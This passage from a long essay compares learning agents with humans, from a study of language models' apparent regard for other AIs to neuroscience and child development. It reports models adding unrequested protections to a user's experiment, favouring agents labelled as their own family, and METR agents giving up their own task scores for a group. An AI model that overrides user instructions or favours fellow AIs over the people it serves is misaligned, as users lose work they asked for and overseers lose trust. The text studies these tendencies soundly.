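- Coworker. The model's jobs fill a shared computing queue, so another agent can't work unless the model gives up some of its places.
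- Peer. An agent on a shared message channel says it is struggling with a difficult proof. The model can offer comfort or help.
- Researcher. A user asks the model to build an experiment that might be unpleasant for the model it studies, such as a task that is impossible to complete. The model can raise concerns, refuse or add protections.

Averaged over all seven settings, Claude Opus 4.8 showed apparent regard 38% of the time and the other models 27% to 32%. Cassel and colleagues work at Anthropic, which makes Claude Opus 4.8, or in its fellows programme. Their results are also a good reason not to rely on this ranking.

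Comforting an agent requires almost no sacrifice, while giving up places in the queue delays the model's own work. Grok was the most willing to give up places, followed by GPT, although these two had the lowest overall averages. Claude was generous with comfort but near the bottom on giving up places, along with Kimi and Gemini, and GPT was the reverse of Claude. If altruism were defined as requiring a sacrifice, the models would rank quite differently. As in Chen's societies, the way agents behave when they have nothing to lose is a poor guide to how they behave when helping requires a sacrifice.

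In the researcher setting, nobody asked for protections in the experiments with impossible tasks, but Claude still gave the studied model a way to leave 29% of the time, compared with 18% for GPT and 2% for Gemini. In 15% of cases, Claude also wrote to the model afterwards to thank it and explain that it had been in an experiment. These protections closely follow the rules for research with human participants, which the models must have encountered in their training text. Protections were more common when the user described the project as AI welfare research than when the user called it safety research or gave no reason.

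### What changes the amount of help

Several follow-up experiments tested whether Claude's behaviour changes as it would if its concern were real. In one, Claude had to choose between continuing its own task and abandoning it to help another agent, whose message came in five versions. Claude continued its task when the message showed no distress or moderate distress, and nearly always helped when it showed high or extreme distress.

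In another experiment, Claude could step in when one agent abused another, but doing so left other conversations unreviewed. The number left unreviewed affected its choice in three of the six conversations tested. In those three, it always intervened when fewer than three would go unreviewed and did so less often as the number grew. Intervening left others who might need help without review, so the experiment shows Claude weighing others' interests more than a willingness to sacrifice its own.

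Claude also showed more concern for larger models. Cassel and colleagues described a proposed experiment and varied which of 66 models was its subject. The number of weights in a model had a rank correlation of 0.86 with how often Claude raised concerns. Once size was accounted for, a model's score on a general knowledge test did not help predict Claude's concern. This pattern could reflect a reasonable guess about which systems are more likely to have welfare, or a habit of associating size with importance.

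Labels had a large effect as well. In a setting where agents needed the same resources, Claude shared in 51% of cases with a GPT-5.5 agent labelled as Claude Opus 4.8, but in only 15% with an Opus 4.8 agent labelled as GPT-5.5. It usually said it was being efficient when it shared with its own model family and focusing on its task when it didn't. It rated the two models as equally capable, at about 75 out of 100.

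Sharing here used up resources that Claude could have used itself, so this is a better test of whether a model will sacrifice more for its own group than a vote or an allocation that takes nothing from the model. It also shows that a label alone can matter when giving requires a sacrifice, provided that the label means something to the model. A model might trust another copy of itself because it expects the copy to reason as it does, but Claude didn't mention such trust. Gemini favoured other Gemini models, while Grok treated other Grok models worse than the rest.

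Cassel and colleagues call the welfare regard "apparent" because they can't rule out that a model dislikes distressed language in general, follows human manners, assumes that it shares the other agent's goals, or extends its helpfulness from users to anyone who asks. They also had to assume that what is good for people, such as kindness or a chance to leave, is good for a model. A model may also suspect that it is being tested, although models said so in fewer than 1% of the transcripts.

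The same uncertainty applies outside planned experiments. Cassel and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. According to METR, agents gave up their own task scores in July 2026 to benefit a larger group. METR described an inclination to help peers. Other commentators have suggested that the agents had a prior commitment to act as part of a group, or a habit that training with many agents had rewarded. Cassel and colleagues add that the agents may have regarded the whole group as themselves, in which case the sacrifice wouldn't have been for anyone else.

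### What these agents can test

Language models are well suited to studying how a norm spreads once a group has one, because a researcher can change a single line in an agent's log and leave everything else the same, which is impossible with a person's memories. Chen used this method to measure how much history a norm needs. gpt-5.6-terra's favouritism peaked after two rounds, while some other models were still becoming more biased after ten or twenty.

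She also tested how an agent's favouritism towards its own group recovers after mistreatment. Two members of the group mistreated the agent for five rounds while the others went along. After fifteen neutral rounds, gpt-5.6-terra's favouritism was 2.3 if nothing more had happened, 6.1 if the offenders had apologised, 6.9 if they had returned the points, and 9.3 if the rest of the group had publicly reprimanded them. The agent can learn what the group accepts from a reprimand, whereas an apology is more informative about the offender.

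Not all of Chen's predictions held. She expected agents to treat a whole group better after one member won a prize and shared it. They treated the winner differently but hardly changed how they treated anyone else. She suggests that one act changes a person's reputation, while agents infer a norm from repeated behaviour. Psychologists could test that idea on people, and simulations like these could help them choose which version to try first. The researchers in Perm similarly recommend using language models for preliminary work but not for final conclusions.

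Chen cites Barrie and Törnberg's argument that behaviour which seems to emerge among language models can't be distinguished from behaviour that leaked in from their training data. She replies that a model merely repeating the results of the minimal group experiments would always favour its own group, whereas her models favoured the other group after seeing their own group do so.

This makes it unlikely that the models were repeating the textbook result, but that is only a narrow version of the objection. People also copy their groups, and novels, histories and psychology textbooks often describe them doing so. The models could have learned from that text to follow whatever the group does, just as they could have learned to favour their own team. Reversing the history changes which behaviour they copy, but it doesn't show where their tendency to copy came from.

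If an agent was trained from scratch, researchers can remove a suspected cause and train it again, as Köster and colleagues did when they changed the colours and the walls. To do the same with a language model, researchers would have to remove every human example of sharing, fairness and loyalty from its training text. They could delete the accounts of economic experiments, but family stories, laws, sports reports and polite letters also contain such examples. A model trained on the remaining text would probably not understand the instructions for a dictator game.

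## How far a deep network resembles the brain

Experiments on agents trained from scratch are more relevant to people if the agents' networks learn somewhat as brains do. One reason to think they do is that both are large, densely connected and nonlinear, so what one can learn from reward, the other might learn too. A nonlinear network can respond to a combination of features, such as a figure being both red and carrying food, while a linear one can only add up the effect of each feature.

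### The argument from dense networks

Researchers seldom put the argument that simply, but McGraw and colleagues come close in their work on artificial fish. They write that artificial networks use "neuron-like units" to perform the same tasks as people, so researchers can use them to find which learning algorithms are "necessary and sufficient" for a psychological task. In a related abstract, McGraw, Lee and Wood describe brains and bodies as "high-dimensional learning systems", meaning learning systems with very many variable quantities.

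Wu and colleagues compare behaviour instead. In a passage that UNSW BusinessThink quotes, they call their findings on memory, future rewards and trust "eerily similar" to what is known about people. They also note that, unlike people, their agents are not influenced by biology or demography.

The strongest version of the argument starts from two similarities between brains and deep networks. Both have enough adjustable connections to produce almost any behaviour, and both change those connections through experience, guided by reward. If the world rewards a certain behaviour, or offers more experience of one group than of another, any learner of this kind will tend to develop the same behaviour or bias. The details of how neurons work would then matter very little.

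Even this version supports only the claim that an algorithm is sufficient. McGraw and colleagues also claim that it is necessary, and showing this would require ruling out every other algorithm.

### How densely are they connected?

Azevedo and colleagues counted about 86 billion neurons in the adult human brain in 2009. Estimates of synapses, the junctions through which one neuron affects another, are rougher, but the total is usually put at around 10¹⁴. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, notes that a fully connected network of N neurons has N² connections. For the brain, that would be about 7.4 × 10²¹, so the share that exists is:

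10¹⁴ / (7.4 × 10²¹) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁻⁸

This is about one possible connection in 74 million. The true share is lower still, because several synapses often join the same two neurons.

Neurons that lie close together connect far more often than distant ones. Song and colleagues (2005), in *Highly Nonrandom Features of Synaptic Connectivity in Local Cortical Circuits*, tested 8,050 possible connections between nearby neurons in the rat visual cortex and found 931, or about 12%. Even this local wiring isn't random, since pairs connected in both directions were about four times as common as chance would predict.

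Artificial networks also vary in how their units are connected. In a "fully connected" layer, each unit receives input from every unit in the previous layer, but usually none from units in its own layer or later ones. The networks of Köster and colleagues' agents begin with two convolutional layers, in which each unit receives input from only a small patch of the picture.

| Network | Share of possible connections that exist |
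|---|---|
| Whole human brain | About 1 in 74 million |
| Nearby neurons in rat visual cortex | About 12% |
| First to second convolutional layer, Köster and colleagues | At most 13% |
| One fully connected layer to the next | 100% |

The 12% and 13% figures are close only by coincidence, since the 13% depends on a patch size the designers chose. But the table shows that "densely connected" describes a patch of cortex reasonably well and the whole brain very badly.

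Density also seems to matter less than the argument assumes. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2019) notes that programmers can often delete more than 90% of a trained network's weights without making it less accurate. Wiring density is therefore a poor reason to accept or reject the comparison with the sparsely wired brain.

### Counting the weights

Köster and colleagues published the layers of their network, so we can count its weights. A fully connected layer with n inputs and m units has n × m weights, plus one threshold for each unit. The LSTM, which carries information forward from earlier steps, has four sets of weights and thresholds for its 256 units. Each unit receives the 64 outputs of the previous layer and the LSTM's 256 previous outputs, so the LSTM has 4 × 256 × (64 + 256 + 1) = 328,704 weights and thresholds.

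| Part of the network | Adjustable numbers |
|---|---|
| Two convolutional layers | 11,312 |
| Two fully connected layers of 64 units | 135,488 |
| LSTM | 328,704 |
| Layers that choose the action | 67,848 |
| Layers that estimate future reward | 66,049 |
| Total | 609,401 |

The total assumes that the convolutional layers add no padding around the edge of the picture. With padding, it would be about 726,000. Both figures leave out a component used only during training.

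The human brain has roughly 160 million times as many synapses as this agent has weights. If a network this small can develop group bias, the bias doesn't require a brain's size, so the difference doesn't count against the experiment. But the same reasoning undermines the density argument. The earlier Q-table held only two numbers, one for each colour, and it still developed a temporary preference for the more familiar colour. If a table so unlike a brain can develop the preference, the network's resemblance to a brain can't explain it.

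### Networks that can fit almost anything

According to Zador, a network with enough free parameters can fit any function. This is the main reason why density and nonlinearity carry so little weight. Zador illustrates the problem with the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8. The natural next number is 10, but this formula also produces the first four numbers exactly, for any value of c:

f(x) = 2x + c · (x − 1)(x − 2)(x − 3)(x − 4)

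The second term is 0 when x is 1, 2, 3 or 4, and 24c when x is 5. The next number is therefore 10 if c is 0, and 42, the alternative Zador mentions, if c is 4/3. Two learners flexible enough to use such formulas could agree on every number they had seen and still make completely different predictions about the next one. In experiments on social behaviour, the new case is a stranger, a game with a single round or an unfamiliar colour.

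Flexible networks learn very different things depending on their training. Spiliopoulos's networks, for instance, defected in nearly all new prisoner's dilemmas or in hardly any, depending on which games they had played before. When a network learns to cooperate, we can therefore infer a lot about its training but very little about what a brain would have learned.

A network that can represent a behaviour also won't necessarily learn it. Baker's selfish agents learned to defect, even though their networks could represent the reciprocity that other agents in his experiments learned. A large enough table could store any policy, but that doesn't mean it learns as a brain does.

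Köster and colleagues rely on more specific similarities. Neuroscientists have used convolutional networks to model the stages of processing in the visual system, and reinforcement learning to model decisions. Köster and colleagues call the combination a "simplified model" of learning in the brain and say it isn't fully biologically plausible.

### A neuron is more complicated than a unit

A typical unit in an artificial network multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs the total if it is positive:

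output = max(0, b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … )

*Single Cortical Neurons as Deep Artificial Neural Networks* (Beniaguev, Segev and London, 2021) tested how well artificial networks could imitate one neuron from the cortex. The researchers needed a network with five to eight layers to predict the neuron's output to the millisecond. When they removed one type of receptor, NMDA, from the neuron's synapses, a network with a single hidden layer was enough. The agents of Köster and colleagues have about seven layers between the picture and the action, which is about the depth needed to imitate one cortical neuron.

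However, the neuron was itself a detailed computer simulation of a rat cell, and much of its complexity may matter only for precise timing, which choosing a partner over several seconds may not require. The result also gives the density argument some support, since if a network can imitate one neuron, a vast network could in principle imitate a brain. But this again concerns what networks can represent, and doesn't show that they would learn the same things as a brain from the same experience.

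### Dopamine and prediction errors

The best evidence for a similarity in learning comes from dopamine, a chemical that some neurons release when an animal gets a reward. Many reinforcement learning algorithms rely on a prediction error, the difference between what the agent expected and what it got:

δ = r + γ · V(s′) − V(s)

Here V(s) is the future reward the agent expects from its current state. The other symbols have the same meanings as in the Q-learning rule, which uses almost the same difference.

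Suppose a light always comes before a drop of juice worth 1. At first the animal expects nothing, so the error when the juice arrives is 1. After enough repetitions it expects the juice as soon as it sees the light, so the error when the juice arrives is 0. If the experimenter then withholds the juice, the error is −1. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys follow this pattern. They fire in a burst when juice comes unexpectedly, fire at the light once the monkey has learned that juice follows it, and fall quiet when expected juice doesn't come.

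Artificial agents later led to a more detailed prediction about these neurons. Some programmers had improved their agents by having them learn the whole range of possible rewards instead of only the average. One way to do this is to give each part of the network a different learning rate for good surprises (α⁺) and bad ones (α⁻). If the reward is either 0 or 10 with equal probability, a part's estimate V stops changing, on average, when:

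α⁺ · (10 − V) = α⁻ · V

If the two rates are equal, V settles at the average, 5. If α⁺ is three times α⁻, it settles at 7.5, and if α⁻ is three times α⁺, it settles at 2.5. It takes a set of such estimates to describe the range of rewards.

Dabney and colleagues (2020), in *A distributional code for value in dopamine-based reinforcement learning*, tested this theory on recordings from mice that received one of seven amounts of reward at random. Some dopamine neurons responded to a middling amount as better than expected, while others, called optimistic, responded to it as worse than expected. The optimistic neurons also responded more strongly to better-than-expected rewards, relative to worse-than-expected ones, as the theory predicts. This is stronger evidence than a model built to fit the data, because the idea came from engineering and the recordings could have contradicted it.

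However, the finding is evidence for a particular kind of agent, and it doesn't apply directly to the agents of Köster and colleagues, which estimate a single number for future reward. Neuroscientists also disagree about what dopamine signals. Jeong and colleagues (2022) argue in *Mesolimbic dopamine release conveys causal associations* that dopamine helps animals learn what causes a reward, and that prediction errors don't explain several of their results.

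The basic prediction error may be enough to produce group bias, as it is in the Q-table example. Köster and colleagues cite research that links dopamine circuits to the mere exposure effect and to habit formation, so a similar process in people is plausible.

### Does the brain use backpropagation?

A prediction error shows that something should change, but a network also has to work out which of its many connections to change. Deep networks use backpropagation, which calculates how much each weight contributed to the error. Take a chain with one input x, one hidden unit h and one output y, where h = w · x and y = v · h. If the output is too low by e, the algorithm changes the first weight, w, in proportion to:

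e · v · x

The change in w depends on v, the strength of a connection further along the chain. A computer can look up v, but neuroscientists know of no way for a synapse to detect the strength of a synapse on another neuron. This objection dates from the early years of backpropagation, when, as Gardner recalls in *Where are the cores in this thing?*, Francis Crick wrote a much-discussed commentary and Gordon Shepherd wrote a critique. Gardner describes the modern networks that followed as effective but unlike neural circuits in their design.

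Lillicrap and colleagues (2016) gave a partial answer in *Random synaptic feedback weights support error backpropagation for deep learning*. When they replaced v in the calculation with a fixed random number, their networks still learned, because the forward weights gradually adjusted to suit the random feedback. Exact backpropagation may therefore be unnecessary. A 2019 review, *Theories of Error Back-Propagation in the Brain*, still calls it an open question how the brain could implement the algorithm, but notes that trained networks develop representations similar to those in some brain areas, which suggests that the brain may use something comparable.

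The agents also get more practice than a person can, because they learn from many games at once. Köster and colleagues ran 1,000 copies of the game in parallel and fed the results to the learning algorithm in batches of 252 sequences, each 100 steps long, so one update could draw on 25,200 steps of play.

These differences matter more for some behaviours than for others. A preference for the more familiar colour can appear without backpropagation, as the two-entry table shows. But the effect of similar colours on the bias depends on how a network generalises, which depends partly on how it learns.

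### Artificial agents and patients inflate balloons

Some researchers have directly compared the internal activity of trained networks with brain recordings. *Low-dimensional factorized neural computations underlie risk-adaptive choices* (Price, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used a game in which a player inflates a balloon and can stop at any time. A larger balloon earns more points, but a burst balloon earns none.

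The 400 deep reinforcement learning agents started from random weights, and ten were trained on each of 40 versions of the balloon game. The versions differed in how much they rewarded large balloons, how much they punished bursts, and whether they showed the agent its reward. The networks had four layers of 64 units, or about 17,000 weights if the recurrent layer was of the simplest kind. The agents played in blocks of 50 balloons of similar size and had to work out from experience how large the balloons in each block could get.

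Price and colleagues sorted the agents by their internal activity into three groups:

- "Bimodal" agents (56.8%) tended to treat balloons as either small or large. They scored higher than the Explorers without bursting significantly more balloons.
- "Explorer" agents (15.0%) cautiously felt their way towards the right size in each block.
- The remaining 28% showed no clear strategy, and Price and colleagues left them out.

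Price and colleagues then had 44 people with epilepsy play a similar game, with about 239 balloons per session. Surgeons had already placed electrodes in these patients' brains for medical reasons, so the team could record 597 individual neurons in the frontal and temporal lobes. They classified 38 of the 47 sessions as Bimodal and 9 as Explorer.

Only 4.2% of neurons in the Bimodal group and 5.6% in the Explorer group responded individually to balloon size, about what chance would produce if the usual 5% threshold applied. So Price and colleagues pooled each group's neurons and summarised their combined activity as a path through a three-dimensional space. In the Bimodal patients, the paths for the three balloon types were ordered by balloon size along an axis, much as they were in the Bimodal agents. The Explorer patients' paths had no such order and didn't resemble those of the Explorer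 agents.

The evidence for the similarity in the Bimodal group, which Price and colleagues call remarkable, is fairly weak. Their statistical tests of the shape of brain activity compare the two groups of patients with each other, not with the agents. It is also easy to find some axis that puts the balloon types in order when there are only three types and hundreds of neurons, although the same method found no clear order in the Explorer patients.

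Price and colleagues report few numbers for both agents and patients, and one of them, the angle between the size axis and the main direction in which activity varied, doesn't support the match. This angle averaged 28° in Bimodal agents and 69° in Explorer agents. For the patients, they give 114° and 65° and describe the relationship as analogous. But in the agents, they had subtracted any angle above 90° from 180°. Doing the same for the patients gives 66° and 65°, which makes the two groups of patients almost identical and puts both closer to the Explorer agents.

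The behavioural comparison also has weaknesses. Price and colleagues used the patients' total scores to sort them into groups, so the Bimodal group's higher scores aren't an independent finding. The tasks also differed, since patients could tell from a balloon's colour what size to expect, whereas agents had to infer it. The agents practised for about 330,000 steps, while the patients were told the rules and then learned within a few hundred balloons.

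Changing one part of a network and seeing whether its similarity to the brain disappears is more informative than noting that both are networks, because it can tie the similarity to a particular feature. *Hippocampus supports multi-task reinforcement learning under partial observability*, a 2025 paper, used this method with agents modelled on the hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory and navigation. The agents had to find their way using either their surroundings or their own turns. Agents with recurrent connections, which carry information from one step to the next, learned both strategies, and their internal activity clearly separated the two. Agents without these connections couldn't learn both, and their activity didn't separate them. The paper also reports that the agents' activity aligns with recordings from animals.

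### Mice and agents that interact

Neither of these tasks is social. *Inter-brain neural dynamics in biological and artificial intelligence systems* (Zhang, Phi and Li, 2025) compared mice and artificial agents that interacted with others of their kind. It recorded neurons in the prefrontal cortex of pairs of mice and divided each animal's activity into a part that varied with its partner's and a part unique to that animal. It applied the same method to the agents' networks. Shared activity appeared as the agents began to interact socially, and disrupting the units that contributed to it reduced their social actions.

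The senior author, Weizhe Hong, says the study has identified "a fundamental principle of how any intelligent system" processes social information, according to UCLA Health's *Study finds parallels between biological and artificial intelligence social behavior*. Mice and one family of artificial agents are a narrow basis for a claim about any intelligent system. Shared activity is also weak evidence for such a principle, because two animals that react to each other's movements will have related brain activity however their brains work. The disruption experiment is better evidence, because it shows that the artificial agents' shared activity contributed to their behaviour.

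In *Neural basis of cooperative behavior in biological and artificial intelligence systems*, Jiang, Gu and colleagues (2026) studied how mice and artificial agents learn to coordinate their actions for a shared reward. Hong says in UCLA Health's *Study reveals how mice and AI learn to cooperate* that the mice and agents independently developed similar strategies and neural representations.

The likeness may come from the task. If a task rewards two players only when they coordinate, successful partners have to keep track of each other, so we should expect similar strategies and some similar internal signals. This supports one part of the density argument, that the demands of the world can lead different learners to the same behaviour, but it doesn't show that they produce that behaviour in the same way. Because both players gain from cooperating, the result is not evidence for or against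 altruism.

### Lessons from vision

Scientists have compared deep networks with brains for longest in vision, where the networks at first looked like an excellent match. Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) challenge that view in *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*. They accept that deep networks predict brain activity and human errors better than other models on large collections of images. But these tests don't show which features produce the good predictions, and a network may succeed using features that people ignore. Bowers and colleagues argue that the networks account for almost none of the findings from experiments in which psychologists change one feature at a time.

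In 2019, Geirhos and colleagues gave people and networks pictures that combined the shape of a cat with the skin of an elephant. People usually saw a cat, while networks trained on a standard set of photographs tended to answer "elephant". The difference would be hard to notice on ordinary photographs, where cats have fur and elephants have grey skin.

In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather and colleagues (2023) looked systematically for such differences between networks and people. They generated images and sounds that a network's internal layers treated as equivalent to natural ones. People often couldn't recognise those made from the later layers. The networks had learned to give the right answers, but they had also learned to treat many things as the same that look or sound completely different to a person.

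This matters for group bias because a bias depends on which individuals the learner treats as alike. Köster and colleagues' experiment doesn't show whether the agents grouped others by the features people would use, because colour was almost the only difference between individuals.

One reply, made in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data* (2023), is that the problem lies in the networks' training data and learning algorithms. However, *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (2025) reports that networks at first became more like the primate visual system as they grew more accurate, but that this trend has since levelled off and in some cases reversed. Yuille and Liu (2018), in *Deep Nets*, had already doubted that deep networks in their current form were the best route to understanding the brain, though they expected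 many aspects of them to last.

Others defend simplified models because they can suggest new ideas about the brain. *On the need for abstract, deep reinforcement learning models in neuroscience*, published in January 2026, gives several examples. In one, researchers used rewards to train a network on tasks like those monkeys had done. Some of its units came to represent the value of a choice, as certain neurons did in the monkeys. The model also predicted that these value signals help the brain learn a task but aren't needed to perform it, an idea that would have been hard to reach through experiments on live animals.

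A network trained to keep track of its position developed units that became active at regular intervals in space, like the brain's grid cells. But Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022) found in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience* that most networks trained on this task don't develop such units. The units appeared only when the designers made particular choices that the task didn't require. A match with the brain is weaker evidence that the two work alike if researchers can try many designs and publish the one that matches.

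### What a brain starts with

Zador objects to the network's starting point. He argues that most animal behaviour comes from the highly structured brains animals are born with, rather than from clever learning. This structure lets them do many things right away and learn others very quickly. A colt can walk within hours, and spiders are born ready to hunt. Related species of deer mice dig burrows of different lengths and shapes, and young raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

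Some of his examples are social. Monkeys raised without seeing a face prefer faces when they first see them. The brain also has an area that specialises in faces, although each individual has to learn which face belongs to whom. An infant therefore starts learning about other people with a network that evolution has already prepared for the task.

The human genome is too small to specify every connection in the brain. Identifying the target of one synapse among 86 billion neurons takes about 36 bits, so a complete list for 10¹⁴ synapses would take about 3.6 × 10¹⁵ bits. The genome has about 3 billion letters of two bits each, or 6 × 10⁹ bits, which is around 600,000 times too few. Zador calls this limit the "genomic bottleneck" and concludes that genes must contain compact rules for wiring a brain. Such rules could still produce a preference for faces, familiar smells or the mother's voice.

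Zador's objection is serious, but it is stronger for some species and behaviours than for others. He says that humans spend longer learning than perhaps any other animal, and most of his clearest cases involve perception and movement in other species. Some of his 2019 claims about the limits of AI are out of date, but his evidence about animals doesn't depend on them.

The agents trained from scratch also start with some useful built-in knowledge about the world, though none of it concerns groups. Their initial weights are random, but a convolutional layer applies the same weights at every position, so an agent that learns to recognise a red figure on the left can recognise one on the right without further training. Köster and colleagues also set the first layer to look at blocks of 8 by 8 pixels, the size of the figures in the game, so the agents never had to learn where one object ends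 and the next begins.

Zador points out that "learning" in an artificial network means storing regularities from data in its weights, whereas in psychology it means a lasting change in an individual's behaviour through experience. Evolution also stores regularities, in the genome, so millions of training steps may correspond to a mixture of evolution and individual learning. Comparing them only with a childhood could be misleading.

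### Similarities that would carry more weight

A similarity between a network and the brain is informative if it could easily have failed to appear and if very different learners don't share it. By that standard, the behaviour of dopamine neurons is more informative than the number of connections. Researchers would also learn more by giving people and networks the same limited experience, changing one thing for both, and checking whether their behaviour changes in the same direction and by a similar amount. They should run the same test on a simple table-based learner. If it matches people as well as the network does, the match is evidence about learning from reward in general, and using a network provides no additional evidence.

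The idea that unequal contact produces group bias could be tested in this way, because it predicts brain activity as well as behaviour. After 28 meetings in the Q-table example, the agent's prediction error would be 0.10 at its next meeting with its own colour and 0.53 at its next meeting with the other colour.

Researchers could have volunteers meet members of two invented groups, one less often than the other, and make encounters with both groups equally rewarding. During the encounters, a scanner would measure activity in brain areas that respond to prediction errors. If people learn as the example assumes, a reward from the less familiar group should at first produce a much larger response, and the difference should fade along with the bias. If the bias appeared before the volunteers had met anyone, or stayed the same after the difference in brain activity had gone, this kind of learning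 couldn't be the whole explanation, even if the network closely resembled a brain in other ways.

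## What the experiments can say about human origins

Even a flawless experiment with from-scratch agents would be evidence only about agents. Applying it to people takes an argument with four steps:

1. An agent that learned from scratch shows the behaviour.
2. General learning can therefore produce it.
3. An evolved mechanism for that behaviour is therefore not required.
4. People may therefore have learned it.

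The evidence for the starting observation varies by behaviour. Agents came to prefer partners of their own colour, and agents that kept meeting the same partner learned to return money and refuse low offers. But no agent that learned only from its own reward kept giving to someone who couldn't repay it, so the argument doesn't yet apply to altruism. The argument also requires agents to do the same thing as people, and choosing a partner is different from dividing money, as people did in Tajfel's experiment.

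The experiments show that general learning can produce the behaviour with the algorithm and environment that the researchers used. The same holds for children only if childhood provides similar experience, and enough of it. Köster and colleagues averaged their agents' choices over blocks of 30 million training steps. A child who is awake for 12 hours a day and makes one decision a second would need almost two years to fill one block.

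It is also true that the behaviour doesn't require an evolved mechanism, if this means one specifically for groups or fairness. But an agent needs a reward and a learning rule. Its designer supplies these, while people's come from evolution. The final step is correct as long as "may" means only that learning remains possible.

The argument can go wrong by confusing three kinds of cause. A sufficient cause can produce a result, a necessary cause is one the result can't occur without, and the actual cause is whatever produced it in a particular case. For example, vaccination is sufficient to give a child measles antibodies, so infection isn't necessary. But a positive antibody test doesn't show whether a particular child had the vaccine, the disease or both. A doctor would need other evidence, such as vaccination records.

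Experiments with agents can show that learning is enough to produce a behaviour without a specialised mechanism, but only evidence about people can identify what actually causes that behaviour in them. Köster and colleagues accept this limit. They conclude that group bias doesn't need innate motives, but they think such motives probably also play a role in people.

### How much a simulation should change the odds

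Suppose a researcher thinks it equally likely that people acquire some behaviour through learning alone and that they have an evolved mechanism for it. She expects the behaviour with a probability of 0.9 if there is an evolved mechanism, but only 0.2 if there is just learning, because she can't see how learning would produce it. People do show the behaviour, so by Bayes' rule the probability of learning alone is:

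(0.5 × 0.2) / (0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.18

A simulation then persuades her to raise the 0.2 to 0.8:

(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.9) ≈ 0.47

The simulation raised the probability that learning explains the behaviour from 18% to 47% by removing the objection that learning could hardly produce it, but an evolved mechanism is still slightly more likely. Even if the simulation had raised the probability that learning would produce the behaviour from 0.2 to 1, the probability that learning is the explanation would have reached only 53%.

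To get much further, she needs an observation of people that the two explanations predict differently. Suppose she thinks a bias would disappear after long contact with a probability of 0.7 if people learned it and 0.2 if they have an evolved mechanism for it. If it does disappear, the probability that people learned it rises from 47% to 76%. Suppose she instead finds the bias in infants who have never met another group, and had given this a probability of 0.1 if the bias is learned and 0.6 if there is an evolved mechanism. The probability that people learned it then falls from 47% to 13%.

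A failed simulation can also change her estimate. If agents in a wide range of realistic settings never learned to give, she might lower the 0.2 to 0.05, which would leave learning with 5%. She should be cautious, though, because the researchers may have used the wrong algorithm or surroundings.

The calculation also assumes that only one of the explanations is right. She could add a third, in which evolution and learning work together. If she gives all three the same initial probability and expects the behaviour with a probability of 0.9 under the new one too, the probability of learning alone is 31% even after the successful simulation.

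### Infants and young children

Learning alone probably does not explain behaviour that appears before a child has had time to learn it. According to *Young Children's Development of Fairness Preference*, 19-month-olds looked longer when one puppet received both items than when each received one, which suggests they expected an equal division. Other experiments found similar expectations at 15 and 16 months, and *The Altruism Prioritization Engine*, a 2025 paper, cites evidence of them at four months.

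A four-month-old has had almost no chance to earn rewards by sharing, so it is hard to explain by trial and error why infants that young expect equal divisions, although they can also learn by watching others. This expectation doesn't establish a social preference, because an infant who looks longer at an unequal division gives nothing up and may only find it surprising.

Older children do make sacrifices. In *The ontogeny of fairness in seven societies*, Blake, McAuliffe and colleagues (2015) tested 866 pairs of children aged 4 to 15. One child in each pair could accept a division of sweets or refuse it, leaving both with nothing. In some rounds the deciding child would get one sweet and the other child four, and in others the amounts were reversed.

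By middle childhood, children in all seven societies refused to get less than the other child. In *A focus on fairness* (2015), Felix Warneken, one of the researchers, reports that only children in the United States, Canada and Uganda also refused to get more by early adolescence. He suggests that they may be "pushed towards" this early, while people elsewhere may acquire it as adults, when they trade more.

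The size of the sacrifice may explain part of the difference. In the Fehr-Schmidt formula, a child refuses one sweet when another child would get four if 1 − 3α is below 0, so α must be above one third. She refuses four sweets when the other child would get one only if 4 − 3β is below 0, so β must be above 1.33. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is below 1, so their account of inequity aversion doesn't explain why a child would give up four sweets to avoid getting more than another child. She may be following a rule she has learned, or trying to look fair.

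The age pattern is similar. *Social Influences on Inequity Aversion in Children* (McAuliffe, Blake and colleagues, 2013) reports that children become averse to getting less than others at around 4 years old and to getting more at around 8. The earlier reaction may not be entirely about fairness. *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness* points out that people also refuse a smaller share when their refusal affects nobody else, perhaps because they are frustrated at getting less than they could have. Refusing a larger share is therefore better evidence of a concern for fairness. It also appears later and varies more between societies, as a learned norm would.

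Antfolk, Marklund and colleagues (2023), in *No Signs of Inclusive Fitness or Reciprocal Altruism in Advantageous Inequity Aversion*, tested two evolutionary explanations on 120 Finnish children aged 4 to 8. Each child divided five erasers among herself, a sibling, a peer and a stranger, and could make the shares equal only by throwing one away. If children are fair in order to help relatives, they should give the spare eraser to the sibling, and if they hope for a later favour, they should give it to the peer. Neither pattern appeared. This is evidence against a preference that depends closely on kinship or expected repayment, but evolution could still have produced a general dislike of inequality.

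The evidence from infants on group preference fits learning better. In 2005, Kelly and colleagues reported that newborns looked equally long at faces of their own and other ethnic groups, while three-month-olds looked longer at faces of their own. In 2006, Bar-Haim and colleagues found the same preference among three-month-olds in Israel and Ethiopia who mainly saw faces of their own group, but not among babies of Ethiopian origin in Israel who regularly saw faces of both groups.

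This is what a learner that has more contact with some groups than others should do, although the babies needed far less experience than the artificial agents. An inborn interest in faces may have helped them. The babies only looked at the faces, so the result doesn't show how they would have treated the people.

*In-group favouritism and out-group discrimination in naturally occurring groups* cites a study in which children aged 3 to 7 were more generous to members of their own group in economic games. In 2011, Dunham, Baron and Carey randomly assigned five-year-olds to colour groups and found that they favoured their own group. Unequal contact during the experiment can't explain this, because the groups were new. The children might have had an evolved readiness to join groups, or they might have learned from their families and nursery schools that belonging to a group matters.

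Köster and colleagues mention an even older finding that unfamiliarity alone can't explain. In 1954 the psychologist Gordon Allport noted that people prejudiced against real groups also said they disliked the "Wallonians", a group researchers had invented for a questionnaire. Nobody had met a Wallonian, so a lack of contact should have affected all respondents equally. The prejudiced respondents seem to have had a general dislike of outsiders, which they could have learned from other groups or inherited.

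### Differences between societies

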